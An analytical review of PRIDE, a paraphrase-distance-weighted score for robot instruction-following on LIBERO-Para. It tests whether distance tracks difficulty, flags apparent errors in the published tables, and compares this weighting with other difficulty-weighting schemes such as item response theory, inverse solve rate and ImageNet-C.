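PRIDE gives a robot more credit for following a more distant rewording, on the assumption that distant rewordings are harder. If that is right, robots should fail more often as paraphrase distance (PD) rises. This should hold for individual sentences, because each sentence gets its own weight. It should also hold across models, because they all get the same weights. An increase of 0.1 in PD should add roughly the same difficulty whether it comes from new nouns or new grammar, since PRIDE gives the same credit for both.

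Kim and colleagues present PD as a measure of difficulty, which is a claim about robots that data can support or refute. A tester could instead reward distance for its own sake, as a judgement about which successes are impressive, without assuming that it tracks difficulty.

### Success falls as distance rises

For each of seven models, Kim and colleagues plotted the average success rate in each cell of LIBERO-Para against the cell's average PD. They summarised each plot with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is −1 if the points lie exactly on a falling straight line and 0 if they show no linear trend. The correlations range from −0.671 to −0.877, all with p below .0001. The square of r is the share of the variation in success rate between cells that a straight line accounts for, which is 45% for the weakest correlation and 77% for the strongest.

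In the published averages by action wording, success also falls as PD rises. Unchanged wording has a mean PD of about 0.10 and an average success rate of 82.7%. The figures are 0.20 and 64.2% for "could you" requests, 0.29 and 57.3% for coordinated commands, and 0.37 and 48.1% for questions. PD describes these averages well: across all eleven forms of action wording, the correlation between mean PD and average success rate is about −0.96, and no form is clearly out of order.

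The p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. They assume 43 independent cells, but the cells are combinations of ten action types and three object types, so a robot that doesn't recognise "cooktop" will do badly in eleven of them.

Kim and colleagues also validated PD on the same ten tasks they used to design it. They built it for commands that name an action and an object, and every test sentence rewords one of ten such commands, so the correlations can't show whether PD would predict failures on other objects, longer instructions or a different kind of robot. Some of the trend may also come from flaws in the test, because sentences whose meaning annotators disputed tend to be far from the original command, and a robot can fail them just because they are unclear.

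### From cells to single sentences

Correlations between averages can be much stronger than correlations between the individual results behind them. Suppose one cell has 100 sentences with a PD of 0.1 and a success rate of 80%, and another has 100 sentences with a PD of 0.4 and a success rate of 50%. A straight line always fits two points exactly, so the correlation between the cell averages is −1. The correlation across the 200 individual attempts is only −0.31, because 20 of the near sentences fail and 50 of the distant ones succeed.

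Kim and colleagues don't report a correlation for individual episodes, but the gap between a model's PRIDE and its success rate is enough to estimate one, given the coefficient of variation (CV) of the weights. The table shows the estimates for a CV of 0.40, the lower limit, and 0.5, the assumed value.

The last column of the table gives the correlation for a much cruder predictor, which only records whether the rewording replaces an object's name with a synonym. This correlation can be calculated from the published success rates with and without the original name.

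| Model | PD and success (CV 0.5) | PD and success (CV 0.40) | Object renamed and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (mixed) | −0.31 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (goal) | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.50 |
| VLA-Adapter | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.37 |
| X-VLA | −0.39 | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| π0.5 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| π0.5 (expert-only) | −0.29 | −0.36 | −0.20 |

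With a CV of 0.5, PD accounts for between 6% and 17% of the variation in individual results. Some of the remaining variation is unpredictable because each episode scores either 0 or 1, partly by luck. Even a perfect forecast of each sentence's chance of success would therefore have a correlation well short of −1. The crude predictor is a useful comparison because the same luck affects it.

PD does worse than the crude predictor for both versions of OpenVLA-OFT and for π0.5 at either value of CV, even though it needs a parser and word embeddings. PD does better for the other four models, but most of that lead disappears if the true CV is well above 0.5.

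The likely reason is that the same increase in PD lowers success by different amounts in different models. Renaming an object raises average PD by about 0.10 and lowers the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT (goal) by 48 points. Moving from an added adverb to a question raises average PD by about 0.25 but lowers the same model's success rate by only 10 points. For Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the two changes lower success by 26 and 28 points, so no fixed weighting of noun changes against grammatical changes could fit both models.

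Kim and colleagues found further evidence of this when they varied alpha, the weight PD gives to keyword similarity. PRIDE fell for every model as they shifted weight from grammar to keywords, most steeply for the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The slope for OpenVLA-OFT (goal) implies a score of about 67 when only grammar counts, slightly above its success rate of 64.7. A PRIDE above the success rate means the model does no worse on sentences with more rearranged grammar. For this model, the structural half of the default weight barely indicates which sentences are hard.

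### Nine examples and three older measures

Kim and colleagues also compared PD with three general measures of text similarity. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words in one text that also occur in the other. METEOR matches single words, counts words with the same stem and dictionary synonyms as matches, and lowers the score if the matched words are scattered. BERTScore matches words by embeddings that depend on the rest of the sentence. The table gives each measure as a distance (one minus the similarity) for the nine rewordings Kim and colleagues chose.

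| Rewording | Success (%) | PD | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully put the cream cheese in the bowl | 90.8 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Put the cheese spread in the vessel | 70.3 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Is the spread supposed to go in the container? | 31.5 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Carefully turn on the stove | 90.8 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Turn on the range | 71.8 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
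| Is the range hot yet? | 33.2 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Carefully open the middle drawer of the cabinet | 90.8 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer | 80.2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The storage unit's middle compartment is currently shut | 31.6 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

In each group of three, PD rises as success falls. BERTScore distances stay in a narrow range, and in the first group they don't follow the order of success. METEOR comes closest to PD, but Kim and colleagues point to the coordinated command "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer". METEOR gives it a distance of 0.01, the same as for adding "carefully", although success is 10.6 points lower with the coordinated command.

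The values for that example are probably a copying error. All three older measures give the coordinated command exactly the same values as the sentence above it, which is very unlikely for two such different sentences. Calculating from the definitions by hand gives the coordinated command a BLEU distance of about 0.69 and a METEOR distance of about 0.19. The same method reproduces the published values for adding "carefully" to the stove and cream cheese instructions, so the hand calculation is probably right.

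A smaller problem is that the values in the row above fit a nine-word original, such as "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside", better than the seven-word instruction in the table. A nine-word original would also explain why the row's published structural distance is 0.05 instead of the expected 0.07.

With the corrected values, BLEU and METEOR also put every group in the right order. Across the nine published rows, the correlation with success is −0.93 for PD, −0.93 for METEOR (before and after correction), −0.87 for BLEU and −0.78 for BERTScore. So on these examples PD predicts success no better than METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie published in 2005 for machine translation. PD has one practical advantage, because a tester can split it into its keyword and structural parts and see which is large.

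The success rates in the table also can't be those of single sentences. Each sentence had 35 runs (seven models with five runs each), so 31 successes would give 88.6% and 32 would give 91.4%. Three different sentences are listed at 90.8%, which falls between the two, and none of the other rates is possible with 35 runs either. The rates must be averages over groups of sentences, but it isn't clear which groups. The two hints in the table have the same type label but rates of 33.2% and 31.6%, while the average for that cell is given elsewhere as 30.4%. The table therefore compares the distance of a single sentence with the success rate of a group, which provides no evidence about single sentences.

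### Rewordings that break language models

Language models make it possible to test far more questions and rewordings. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reword factual questions so that other models answer them wrongly. A rewording earned a reward only if a separate model judged that it kept the meaning. The researchers then took questions that the model Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly in their original form, and compared the rewordings that led it to answer wrongly with those that didn't.

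The rewordings that broke answers overlapped heavily with those that did not, both in the change in word count and in the change in dependency tree depth (the longest path from the root to any word). After standardising these features, Yu and colleagues found that the ones that broke answers were slightly longer on average and had somewhat more complex syntax, but these differences were far too small to predict which rewording would fail.

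This is evidence against using structural distance as a weight, but it is not decisive. Tree depth is a cruder measure than the number of edits between two trees. The generator had also learned to write challenging rewordings, so the comparison probably includes few trivial changes, such as an added "carefully", for which PD predicts the fewest failures. A narrow range of distances makes any link with difficulty harder to see.

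Yu and colleagues got a clearer separation when they embedded each question together with the model's answer and measured the distance between these embeddings. But a wrong answer differs from a right one, so including the answer partly builds the failure into the measure. Testers also could not use this distance as a weight, because they can compute it only after the model has answered.

Two other studies suggest that a given type of rewording has no fixed difficulty. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), changing the grammatical voice lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%. On a test of social bias, it lowered accuracy by 7.34% for questions about disability but raised it by 3.1% for questions about sexual orientation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 reworded prompts that ask a model to grade answers. Grouping the prompts by syntax, length or choice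 of verb explained agreement between models no better than grouping them at random. This result bears on PD only indirectly, because it concerns agreement rather than accuracy.

The evidence that distance tracks difficulty comes from models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes between layers. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 user requests, each with ten rewordings, and scored the responses with a model trained to rate them. For each request, they compared the hidden state for the original with the hidden state for the rewording that got the worst response, taking both from the last word fragment of the text, halfway through the network. The further apart the two states were, the more response quality tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

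That correlation has one point per request, so it shows which requests suffer most from their worst rewording, not whether distance can identify the worst of a request's ten rewordings. Fu and Barez also found that the worst rewordings were further from the original than two rewordings of the same request typically were from each other. This is a poor baseline because GPT-4 wrote all the rewordings, which could make them resemble one another more than they resemble the original. A fairer comparison would use the average distance from the original to all ten. Fu and Barez cite earlier research which found that the worst rewordings differ between models, and that perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, hardly helps to detect them.

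### A predictor that ignores the rewording

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (October 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues predicted failures well without using the rewording. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, each with six rewritten versions. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly but failed 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions, or 8.1%. For each original question, the researchers calculated the model's margin, which is its internal score for the correct option minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong option.

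The margin predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC was 0.787. So a model that only just gets a question right is likely to get some rewording of it wrong, and much of the difficulty comes from the question itself.

Distance does improve the prediction. Hu and colleagues measured how far a rewrite moved the hidden state at a late layer and how much that difference grew over the next few layers. Adding both measures to the margin raised the AUROC to 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma. They tested the predictor on questions and types of rewrite that were not in the data used to fit it.

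To separate the effect of the rewording from that of the question, they looked at 92 questions for which Qwen failed some rewrites and passed others. Pairing each failed rewrite with each successful one of the same question gave 625 pairs. The failed rewrite had moved the hidden state further in 68.0% of the pairs. Predictions based on the type of rewrite alone were right in 62.1% of pairs, and those based on the growth of the difference were right in 77.8%. So distance inside the tested model tracks difficulty, but it predicts failure only slightly better than the type of rewrite does. PD is a less direct measure, since its embeddings come from a separate model.

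An automated audit rejected three of the six types of rewrite because they did not reliably preserve the task, but the full predictor did about as well on the examples that passed. On a different set of questions, Hu and colleagues tried four orders of the answer options. Of 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. This result is harder to reconcile with any fixed weight, because difficulty in that test depended on the rest of the prompt as well as on the rewording.

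### One noun, another task

The clearest counterexample in robotics is replacing "cabinet" with "sideboard". This changes only one noun, but CoBoVLA, Arora and colleagues' model, mistook 32 of 34 such rewordings for a different task.

CoBoVLA produced the right instruction codes for 3,459 of the 4,092 rewordings and succeeded on 91.0% of those, about the same as on the original sentences. When it misread a rewording and produced the wrong codes, it succeeded 27.2% of the time. In 181 cases it produced the codes for a different LIBERO-Goal task, and the robot never succeeded. One synonym, "sideboard", accounted for about 18% of those cases.

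CoBoVLA also did slightly worse on sentences that change only the object (84.9%) than on those that change only the action (89.1%), even though the object-only sentences have a lower average PD (about 0.09 compared with 0.17). That difference in success is small enough to be chance. Its success rate of 81.1% and PRIDE of 78.5 are stronger evidence, because they imply a correlation between PD and success of only about −0.13, assuming a CV of 0.5. Arora and colleagues trained its language stage on 27,222 generated rewordings of robot instructions, whereas Kim and colleagues validated PD on models that had mostly seen one sentence per task. PD may be a reasonable guide to difficulty for models like those Kim and colleagues used, but a poor one for models trained to handle rewordings.

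The "sideboard" case suggests that the margin could be adapted for robots. A tester could use the tested model's representation of the text to measure how much closer a rewording is to its original instruction than to the nearest of the other nine. A rewording close to its original would still count as hard if it were almost as close to another task's instruction.

### What a stronger validation would need

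A stronger test would compare two individual rewordings of the same instruction and check whether the one with the higher PD has the lower success rate, much as Hu and colleagues did with their pairs. Comparing only within an instruction prevents differences between tasks from being mistaken for effects of wording. The evaluation of the seven models came to about 143,000 episodes, so the results needed for this test already exist. Confidence intervals should again come from resampling whole tasks.

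The test should also use tasks, models and types of rewording that played no part in choosing the measure. If a tester tunes alpha to get the strongest correlation on LIBERO-Para, that correlation is no longer evidence that PD works. Ten instructions are too few to split convincingly, so the test would need new tasks. Studies of language models are much larger. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) sets the task of predicting whether a model will answer a given prompt correctly, using 11,469 prompts with nine variations each. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) describes a design with five models and 9,000 variants written to vary specific linguistic features.

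PD should then have to beat simple alternatives on the same sentences, such as whether an object has a new name, the share of words in common, METEOR, sentence length, and the average success rate of the sentence's type on other models. The first of these already matches or beats PD for several robots. If none of them matched or beat PD on new tasks, that would be good evidence that the embeddings and the parser are worth including.

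Two further checks would be easy to run. Plotting failures against keyword distance and structural distance separately would show whether 0.1 of one is about as hard as 0.1 of the other. Repeating the analysis without the sentences whose meaning people dispute would show how much of the correlation comes from unclear instructions, although annotators would first have to read the other 95% of the set.

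## Weights taken from difficulty levels or from model results

If paraphrase distance is only a rough guide to difficulty, a tester could base the weights on another measure. Researchers who test AI models have asked people to rate the difficulty of questions, counted how many models solve each one, and predicted difficulty from a question's content. They designed most of these methods to separate hard questions from easy ones. The exception discussed here is ImageNet-C, a 2019 test of image classifiers that, like PRIDE, scores altered versions of the same input.

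### Levels that people assign

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolyMath*, sorted 500 mathematics problems into four levels of 125, from school word problems to top olympiads and research mathematics. People with strong mathematical expertise assigned the levels, and two more experts confirmed each one. The weight doubles at every level:

weighted accuracy = (1 × a₁ + 2 × a₂ + 4 × a₃ + 8 × a₄) / 15

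Here a₁ to a₄ are a model's accuracies from the lowest level to the top. Eight successes at the lowest level count as much as one at the top, and the top level makes up 53% of the total weight. A model with accuracies of 95%, 70%, 50% and 40% has a plain average of 63.8% and a weighted score of 50.3%. A second model with accuracies of 90%, 60%, 40% and 50% has a lower plain average, 60.0%, but a higher weighted score, 51.3%.

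The experts' checks support the order of the levels but not the size of the weights. Doubling is a convention, and how much harder the top level is depends on the model. The two strongest models that Wang and colleagues highlight solved about 40% of the top-level problems. If such a model solves 95% of the easiest problems, it is about 2.4 times as likely to solve one of those as a top-level problem. For a model that solves 95% of the easiest problems but 5% of the top-level ones, the ratio is 19.

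PolyMath includes altered versions of each input, since every problem comes in 18 languages. Each problem has the same weight in every language, so a model gets no extra credit for solving it in a language it handles badly. The weighting therefore doesn't measure robustness to the change of language.

### Counting successes and failures

The simplest way to base weights on results is to divide by the solve rate. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, include this method under the name inverse-difficulty weighting:

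weight of question m ∝ 1 / pₘ

Here pₘ is the share of all attempts, across models and repeated trials, that solve question m. The method keeps pₘ slightly away from 0 and 1 so that a question nobody solves still has a finite weight. It then scales the weights to add up to 1.

If the solve rates of three questions are 90%, 50% and 10%, their weights are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.76. A model that solves only the hardest question scores 76, and one that solves only the other two scores 24. In effect, each question has the same total credit, divided equally among the successful attempts at it. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets all of that question's credit, even if it was a lucky guess.

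Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models, using four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each and 80 attempts per problem. Most methods ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did. Difficulty-weighted methods and some voting rules were among the few that differed most. The lowest agreement with accuracy, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.68 to 0.79 across the four competitions. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, so without ties 0.68 means that about 30 of the 190 pairs of models were in reverse order. This shows that the choice of weights matters, but it doesn't show which ranking is better, because the methods were compared only with accuracy.

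A solve rate also ignores which models failed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, a paper whose earlier version called the method RankLLM, estimate question difficulty and model ability from each other:

ability of model m ∝ sum of difficulty(q) / S(q) over the questions q it solves

difficulty of question q ∝ sum of ability(m) / F(m) over the models m that fail it

S(q) is the number of models that solve question q, and F(m) is the number of questions that model m fails. The calculation starts with equal scores and repeats the two steps until the scores settle. At each step it also mixes in a small equal share for every model and question, which guarantees a single solution. It leaves out questions that all models solve or all models fail.

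The table shows a small invented case, with the final scores calculated without the equal share.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | solved | failed | solved | 0.47 |
| Model B | solved | solved | failed | 0.29 |
| Model C | failed | solved | failed | 0.24 |
| Difficulty | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.41 | |

In the first round, every model has an ability of 1/3. Model C fails two questions, so half of its ability goes to each. The difficulties of the three questions are then 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Model A gets half of question 1's difficulty and all of question 3's, or 1/12 + 1/2 = 7/12.

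A and B each solve two questions, but A scores much higher because only A solves question 3. Two models solve question 1 and two solve question 2, but question 2 gets four times the difficulty score of question 1 because the strongest model fails it. Question 2 even ranks as harder than question 3, which only one model solves. A single failure by a strong model can make an ordinary question look hard, at least in a pool this small.

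Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 30 models and 35,550 questions. To check the difficulty scores, they asked 20 people which of two questions on the same subject was harder, for 70 pairs. The method agreed with the majority on 63 pairs (90%), while a simple count of the models that failed each question agreed on 44 (62.9%). The method's agreement with individual raters was much lower, between 37% and 74% for the ten whose figures appear in the paper. The raters judged difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for a model.

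After Zhang and colleagues randomly removed 15 of the 30 models, the rank correlation with the original scores was still 0.938 for questions and 0.993 for models. But random removal leaves a similar mix of strong and weak models. When they used only models of similar size, agreement with the human majority fell from 90% to between 38.6% and 64.3%. The large models alone rated 58% of the questions as overly easy. A pool that becomes stronger over time would change in much the same way, so the random-removal test probably makes the weights look more durable than they are.

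The method moved models an average of 1.6 places from their ranking by plain accuracy, and four at most. The small model Qwen2-0.5B ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite despite lower accuracy (20.2% against 30.5%), because it solved more of the hard questions (5.5% against 2.4%). Some of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so guessing could account for part of that difference.

### Item response theory

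Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, also estimates ability and difficulty together. Its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives the probability that a model with ability θ solves a question with difficulty b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability P of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower. The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by a discrimination value a, which is high for questions that separate strong models from weak ones. The three-parameter model adds a chance c of guessing correctly, so the probability becomes c + (1 − c)P. With four answer options and c = 0.25, a model whose ability is one unit below the difficulty succeeds 45% of the time instead of 27%.

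The one-parameter model estimates difficulty but does not give more weight to successes on harder questions. If every tested model answers the same questions, each one's estimated ability depends only on how many it gets right. On LIBERO-Para, every robot gets the same sentences, so the one-parameter model would rank the robots exactly as the success rate does. Difficulty matters when models answer different questions, because 60% on a hard exam can indicate more ability than 80% on an easy one. The two-parameter model does weight successes, but by each question's discrimination, not its difficulty.

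In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two invented models each solved 85 of 100 questions, but one solved five of the nine hard questions and the other solved four. The one-parameter model gave them the same score, while the new method gave them 100 and 95.5. Zhang and colleagues treat the tie as an error because they had defined whichever invented model solved more hard questions as the better one. The simulation therefore confirms that their method rewards success on hard questions, but it doesn't show that a ranking should reward it.

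Their human comparison also seems to understate how well item response theory performs. Its three versions agreed with the majority on only 50.0% to 52.9% of pairs, which is about chance. But with complete data, the one-parameter model ranks questions in the same order as a count of failures, which agreed on 62.9%. Ties could explain some of the difference and a poor fit the rest, so the count of failures is the fairer baseline.

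The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used an approach inspired by item response theory to place American and Chinese models on one scale across benchmarks in five domains. Each 200-point gain triples a model's odds of solving a task, so a model with a 50% chance would have a 75% chance after gaining 200 points and a 90% chance after 400. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models.

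### Predicting difficulty from content

Some tests generate new questions for every run, so nobody can know the solve rates in advance. *KGHaluBench* does this with Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asks for an overview of a randomly chosen person or thing, including three specific facts. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, estimate its difficulty from how complex the requested facts are and how popular the subject is:

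difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^−k(complexity − popularity))

Popularity combines page views, links and similar counts, and k sets the steepness of the curve. With k = 1, a complexity of 0.7 and a popularity of 0.2 give a difficulty of 0.62. Swapping the two values gives 0.38. The score for a whole run is then

weighted accuracy = accuracy × (difficulty of this run / average difficulty of all runs)

A model with 50% accuracy on a run 4% harder than average gets an adjusted score of 52%. The adjustment makes up for an unlucky draw of questions and, unlike PRIDE, doesn't reward particular successes within a run.

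These weights also depend partly on model results. Robertson and colleagues used 51,000 answers from 34 models to set the importance of each feature, keeping 30% of the data for validation. On the validation data, estimated difficulty had a moderate rank correlation (−0.403) with the models' scores.

The weighting had little effect on the final results. Across 25 models, mean accuracy went from 45.30% to 45.25%, and the average standard deviation between runs of the same model fell from 2.57 to 2.45 points. There was probably little variation for the weighting to remove. A run has 150 questions with three facts each, and if the 450 facts were independent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

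### Dividing by a reference model's errors

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. The object in the picture stays the same, so the correct answer does too. Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, adjust for this with the errors of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each corruption c,

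corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later classifier, scores 76.7 overall, with 57 for brightness changes and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

The choice of baseline can change the ranking, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". Suppose model P has error rates of 20% on a mild corruption and 60% on a severe one, while model Q has 30% and 48%. Q has the lower average error rate, 39% against 40%. If the reference model's error rates are 40% and 80%, dividing by them gives corruption errors of 50% and 75% for P, and 75% and 60% for Q. P then has the lower average, 62.5% against 67.5%.

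P gains because dividing by the reference errors makes each point of error on the mild corruption count twice as much as a point on the severe one. PRIDE does the opposite, giving larger changes more weight. The closest thing to a measure of distance in ImageNet-C is its five severity levels, which count equally within each corruption.

A second score subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted images before dividing the model's result by AlexNet's. By this relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer classifiers made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images. The subtraction has the same purpose as comparing a robot's success on reworded instructions with its success on the original wording.

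### Where the weights disagree

The methods differ in what their designers wanted to compare and in how much they depend on model results.

| Source of weights | Designed for | Results needed to set the weights |
|---|---|---|
| PRIDE | Altered versions of one input | None |
| PolyMath | Whole questions | None |
| Inverse solve rate | Whole questions | All models under comparison |
| EIP and item response theory | Whole questions | All models under comparison |
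| KGHaluBench | Whole questions | A separate set of runs, used once |
| ImageNet-C | Altered versions of one input | One reference model |

A test with two instructions shows how far linguistic and result-based weights can differ. "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer" has a paraphrase distance of 0.25. "Put the bowl on top of the sideboard" only renames an object, and instructions of that type average 0.11. Suppose eight of ten robots follow the first instruction and two follow the second. Robot A follows only the first, and robot B follows only the second.

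| Weights | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (success rate) | 50 | 50 |
| Paraphrase distance | 69 | 31 |
| Inverse solve rate | 20 | 80 |
| Inverse solve rate, after nine robots in ten learn "sideboard" | 53 | 47 |

Robot A's successes count as harder if difficulty is measured by paraphrase distance, but robot B's do if it is measured by solve rate. In the last row, B's score drops by 33 points and B loses its lead, although neither robot has changed.

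Kim and colleagues' results for LIBERO-Para show a milder version of the same disagreement. Questions have about 3.1 times the average paraphrase distance of sentences with an added adverb, but weighting by inverse solve rate would give them only 1.5 times the weight. Sentences that rename an object have 1.6 times the average distance of those that keep its name, and would get 1.8 times the weight by inverse solve rate.

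The solve-rate figure for new names also depends on which models are in the pool. It is 2.2 for a pool of the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT and 1.4 for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 alone. The ratio by paraphrase distance is 1.6 in every case because it is calculated from the text, so scores from different laboratories stay comparable. The keyword and structural parts of the distance also show why a weight is high.

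A solve rate doesn't show why a sentence is difficult. A low rate may mean that the wording is unusual, that the task is difficult in any wording, or that the sentence is faulty. If most robots fail an ambiguous sentence such as "put the vessel on top of the cupboard", inverse weighting gives it one of the largest weights in the test. Linguistic weights can miss large differences in difficulty between similar texts. When Wang and colleagues plotted text embeddings of the PolyMath problems, the top three difficulty levels partly overlapped, although the experts considered them clearly different.

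Methods designed for whole questions need one more change before a tester can use them for rewordings. If robots often fail to open the top drawer and put the bowl in it even when given the original instruction, every rewording gets a heavy weight, and the score rewards dexterity rather than robustness to rewording. Dividing the success rate on the original instruction by the success rate on the rewording would remove most of this effect. A tester could calculate these ratios once, on a varied group of reference robots, and publish them with the benchmark. The weights would then be based on real failures and would not change each time someone adds a robot, though they would slowly go out of date as robots improved.

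## What the weighted score changed in published robot results

Weighting successes by paraphrase distance did not change the ranking of the seven robot configurations that Kim and colleagues tested. Overestimation is the gap between the success rate and the weighted score, divided by the success rate.

| Model | SR | PRIDE | Overestimation (%) | Rank on both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 46.3 | 36.1 | 22.0 | 6 |
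| π0.5 (expert-only) | 39.1 | 32.0 | 18.2 | 7 |
| X-VLA | 62.1 | 52.7 | 15.1 | 5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (mixed) | 63.7 | 56.3 | 11.6 | 4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (goal) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 9.1 | 3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| π0.5 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 8.4 | 2 |

Some of the gaps between models did change. X-VLA is 2.6 points behind OpenVLA-OFT (goal) on success rate but 6.1 points behind on PRIDE. Kim and colleagues call the two architectures' PRIDE scores comparable despite the difference in model size (0.9 and 7.5 billion parameters), but that description fits their success rates better. At the bottom of the ranking, VLA-Adapter's lead over π0.5 (expert-only) shrinks from 7.2 points on success rate to 4.1 on PRIDE.

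The weighting also led Kim and colleagues to conclude that VLA-Adapter and π0.5 (expert-only) succeed mainly on easy rewordings, while π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are more uniformly robust. Their conclusion is convincing for VLA-Adapter but not for π0.5 (expert-only), because a low success rate inflates overestimation. The estimated correlation between distance and success avoids that problem, and for π0.5 (expert-only) it is −0.29, no stronger than for the top-ranked Xiaomi-Robotics-0. X-VLA would have been a better second example, because its correlation is almost as strong as VLA-Adapter's.

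### Models designed for rewording

In August 2026, Yin and Zhang published Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR), a modification for existing VLA models. T5, a text-only language model, encodes the instruction separately from the camera images. Yin and Zhang feed T5's output into the VLA model at the point where the model combines the task with the scene, and they retrain the part that generates movements using only the ten original sentences. They also built ParaVLA, a model with 0.33 billion parameters that keeps text and images separate until it generates movements.

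CoBoVLA, which Arora and colleagues published in November 2026, separates language from movement more strictly. Its first stage converts the words into codes, and the later stages receive only those codes.

The table gives the published scores, with overestimation calculated from them.

| Model | SR | PRIDE | Overestimation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.47 | 2.6 | 42 |
| SmolVLA with GSR | 49.12 | 41.4 | 15.7 |
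| VLA-Adapter (second test) | 46.82 | 36.7 | 21.6 |
| VLA-Adapter with GSR | 70.94 | 62.0 | 12.6 |
| ParaVLA | 72.51 | 66.9 | 7.7 |
| π0.5 with GSR | 75.59 | 70.4 | 6.9 |
| π0.5 with GSR, trained twice as long | 75.76 | 70.3 | 7.2 |
| CoBoVLA | 81.1 | 78.5 | 3.2 |

SmolVLA has by far the highest overestimation, but this is weak evidence of which sentences it can handle. It solved only about 183 of the 4,092 rewordings, so a gap of two points is a large share of its success rate. The estimated correlation between distance and success is also just −0.18.

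These results include the only case so far in which PRIDE changes the ranking of two different models. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has a slightly higher success rate than π0.5 with GSR (76.0% to 75.59%) but a lower PRIDE score (69.2 to 70.4). The difference in success rate amounts to about 17 sentences, and the difference in PRIDE is equivalent to about 28 successes on questions that also rename the object.

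Yin and Zhang present their PRIDE score of 70.4 as a record, but it is hard to say how much GSR contributed. Their unmodified π0.5 succeeded on 73.60% of the rewordings, and they give no PRIDE score for it. If its overestimation was 8.4%, like that of the π0.5 that Kim and colleagues tested, its PRIDE score would have been about 67, and GSR would have added about three points. The instruction given to T5 also has little effect on this model. π0.5 still succeeded in 74.0% of episodes when Yin and Zhang gave T5 the instruction for a different task, but in only 2.88% when they gave the wrong instruction to the model's own language input instead.

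CoBoVLA's low overestimation comes partly from its training on generated rewordings, since a sentence far from the original instruction may be close to one used to train its language stage. Arora and colleagues removed the 74 rewordings that exactly matched a LIBERO-Para sentence, but near matches could remain. Kim and colleagues had decided against testing this kind of training because rewordings from a language model might overlap with the benchmark.

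The extra sentences don't fully explain the result. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA on the same rewordings, and it succeeded in 36.5% of 200 test episodes, while CoBoVLA succeeded in 78.5% of them. However, separating language from movement may not be necessary. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on reworded instructions without changing its design, and the loss from rewording on LIBERO-Goal fell from 36.8 points to 4.0, though on an easier set of rewordings than LIBERO-Para.

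The figure 78.5 appears three times in CoBoVLA's results: as its PRIDE score, as its success rate on those 200 episodes, and as its success rate on rewordings that change both the action and the object. The PRIDE score is plausible, though the repetition could look like a copying error. Weighting CoBoVLA's success rates for the three groups of rewordings (action only, object only and both) by each group's share of the total distance gives about 80. The score would be slightly lower if the model also did worse on the more distant sentences within each group.

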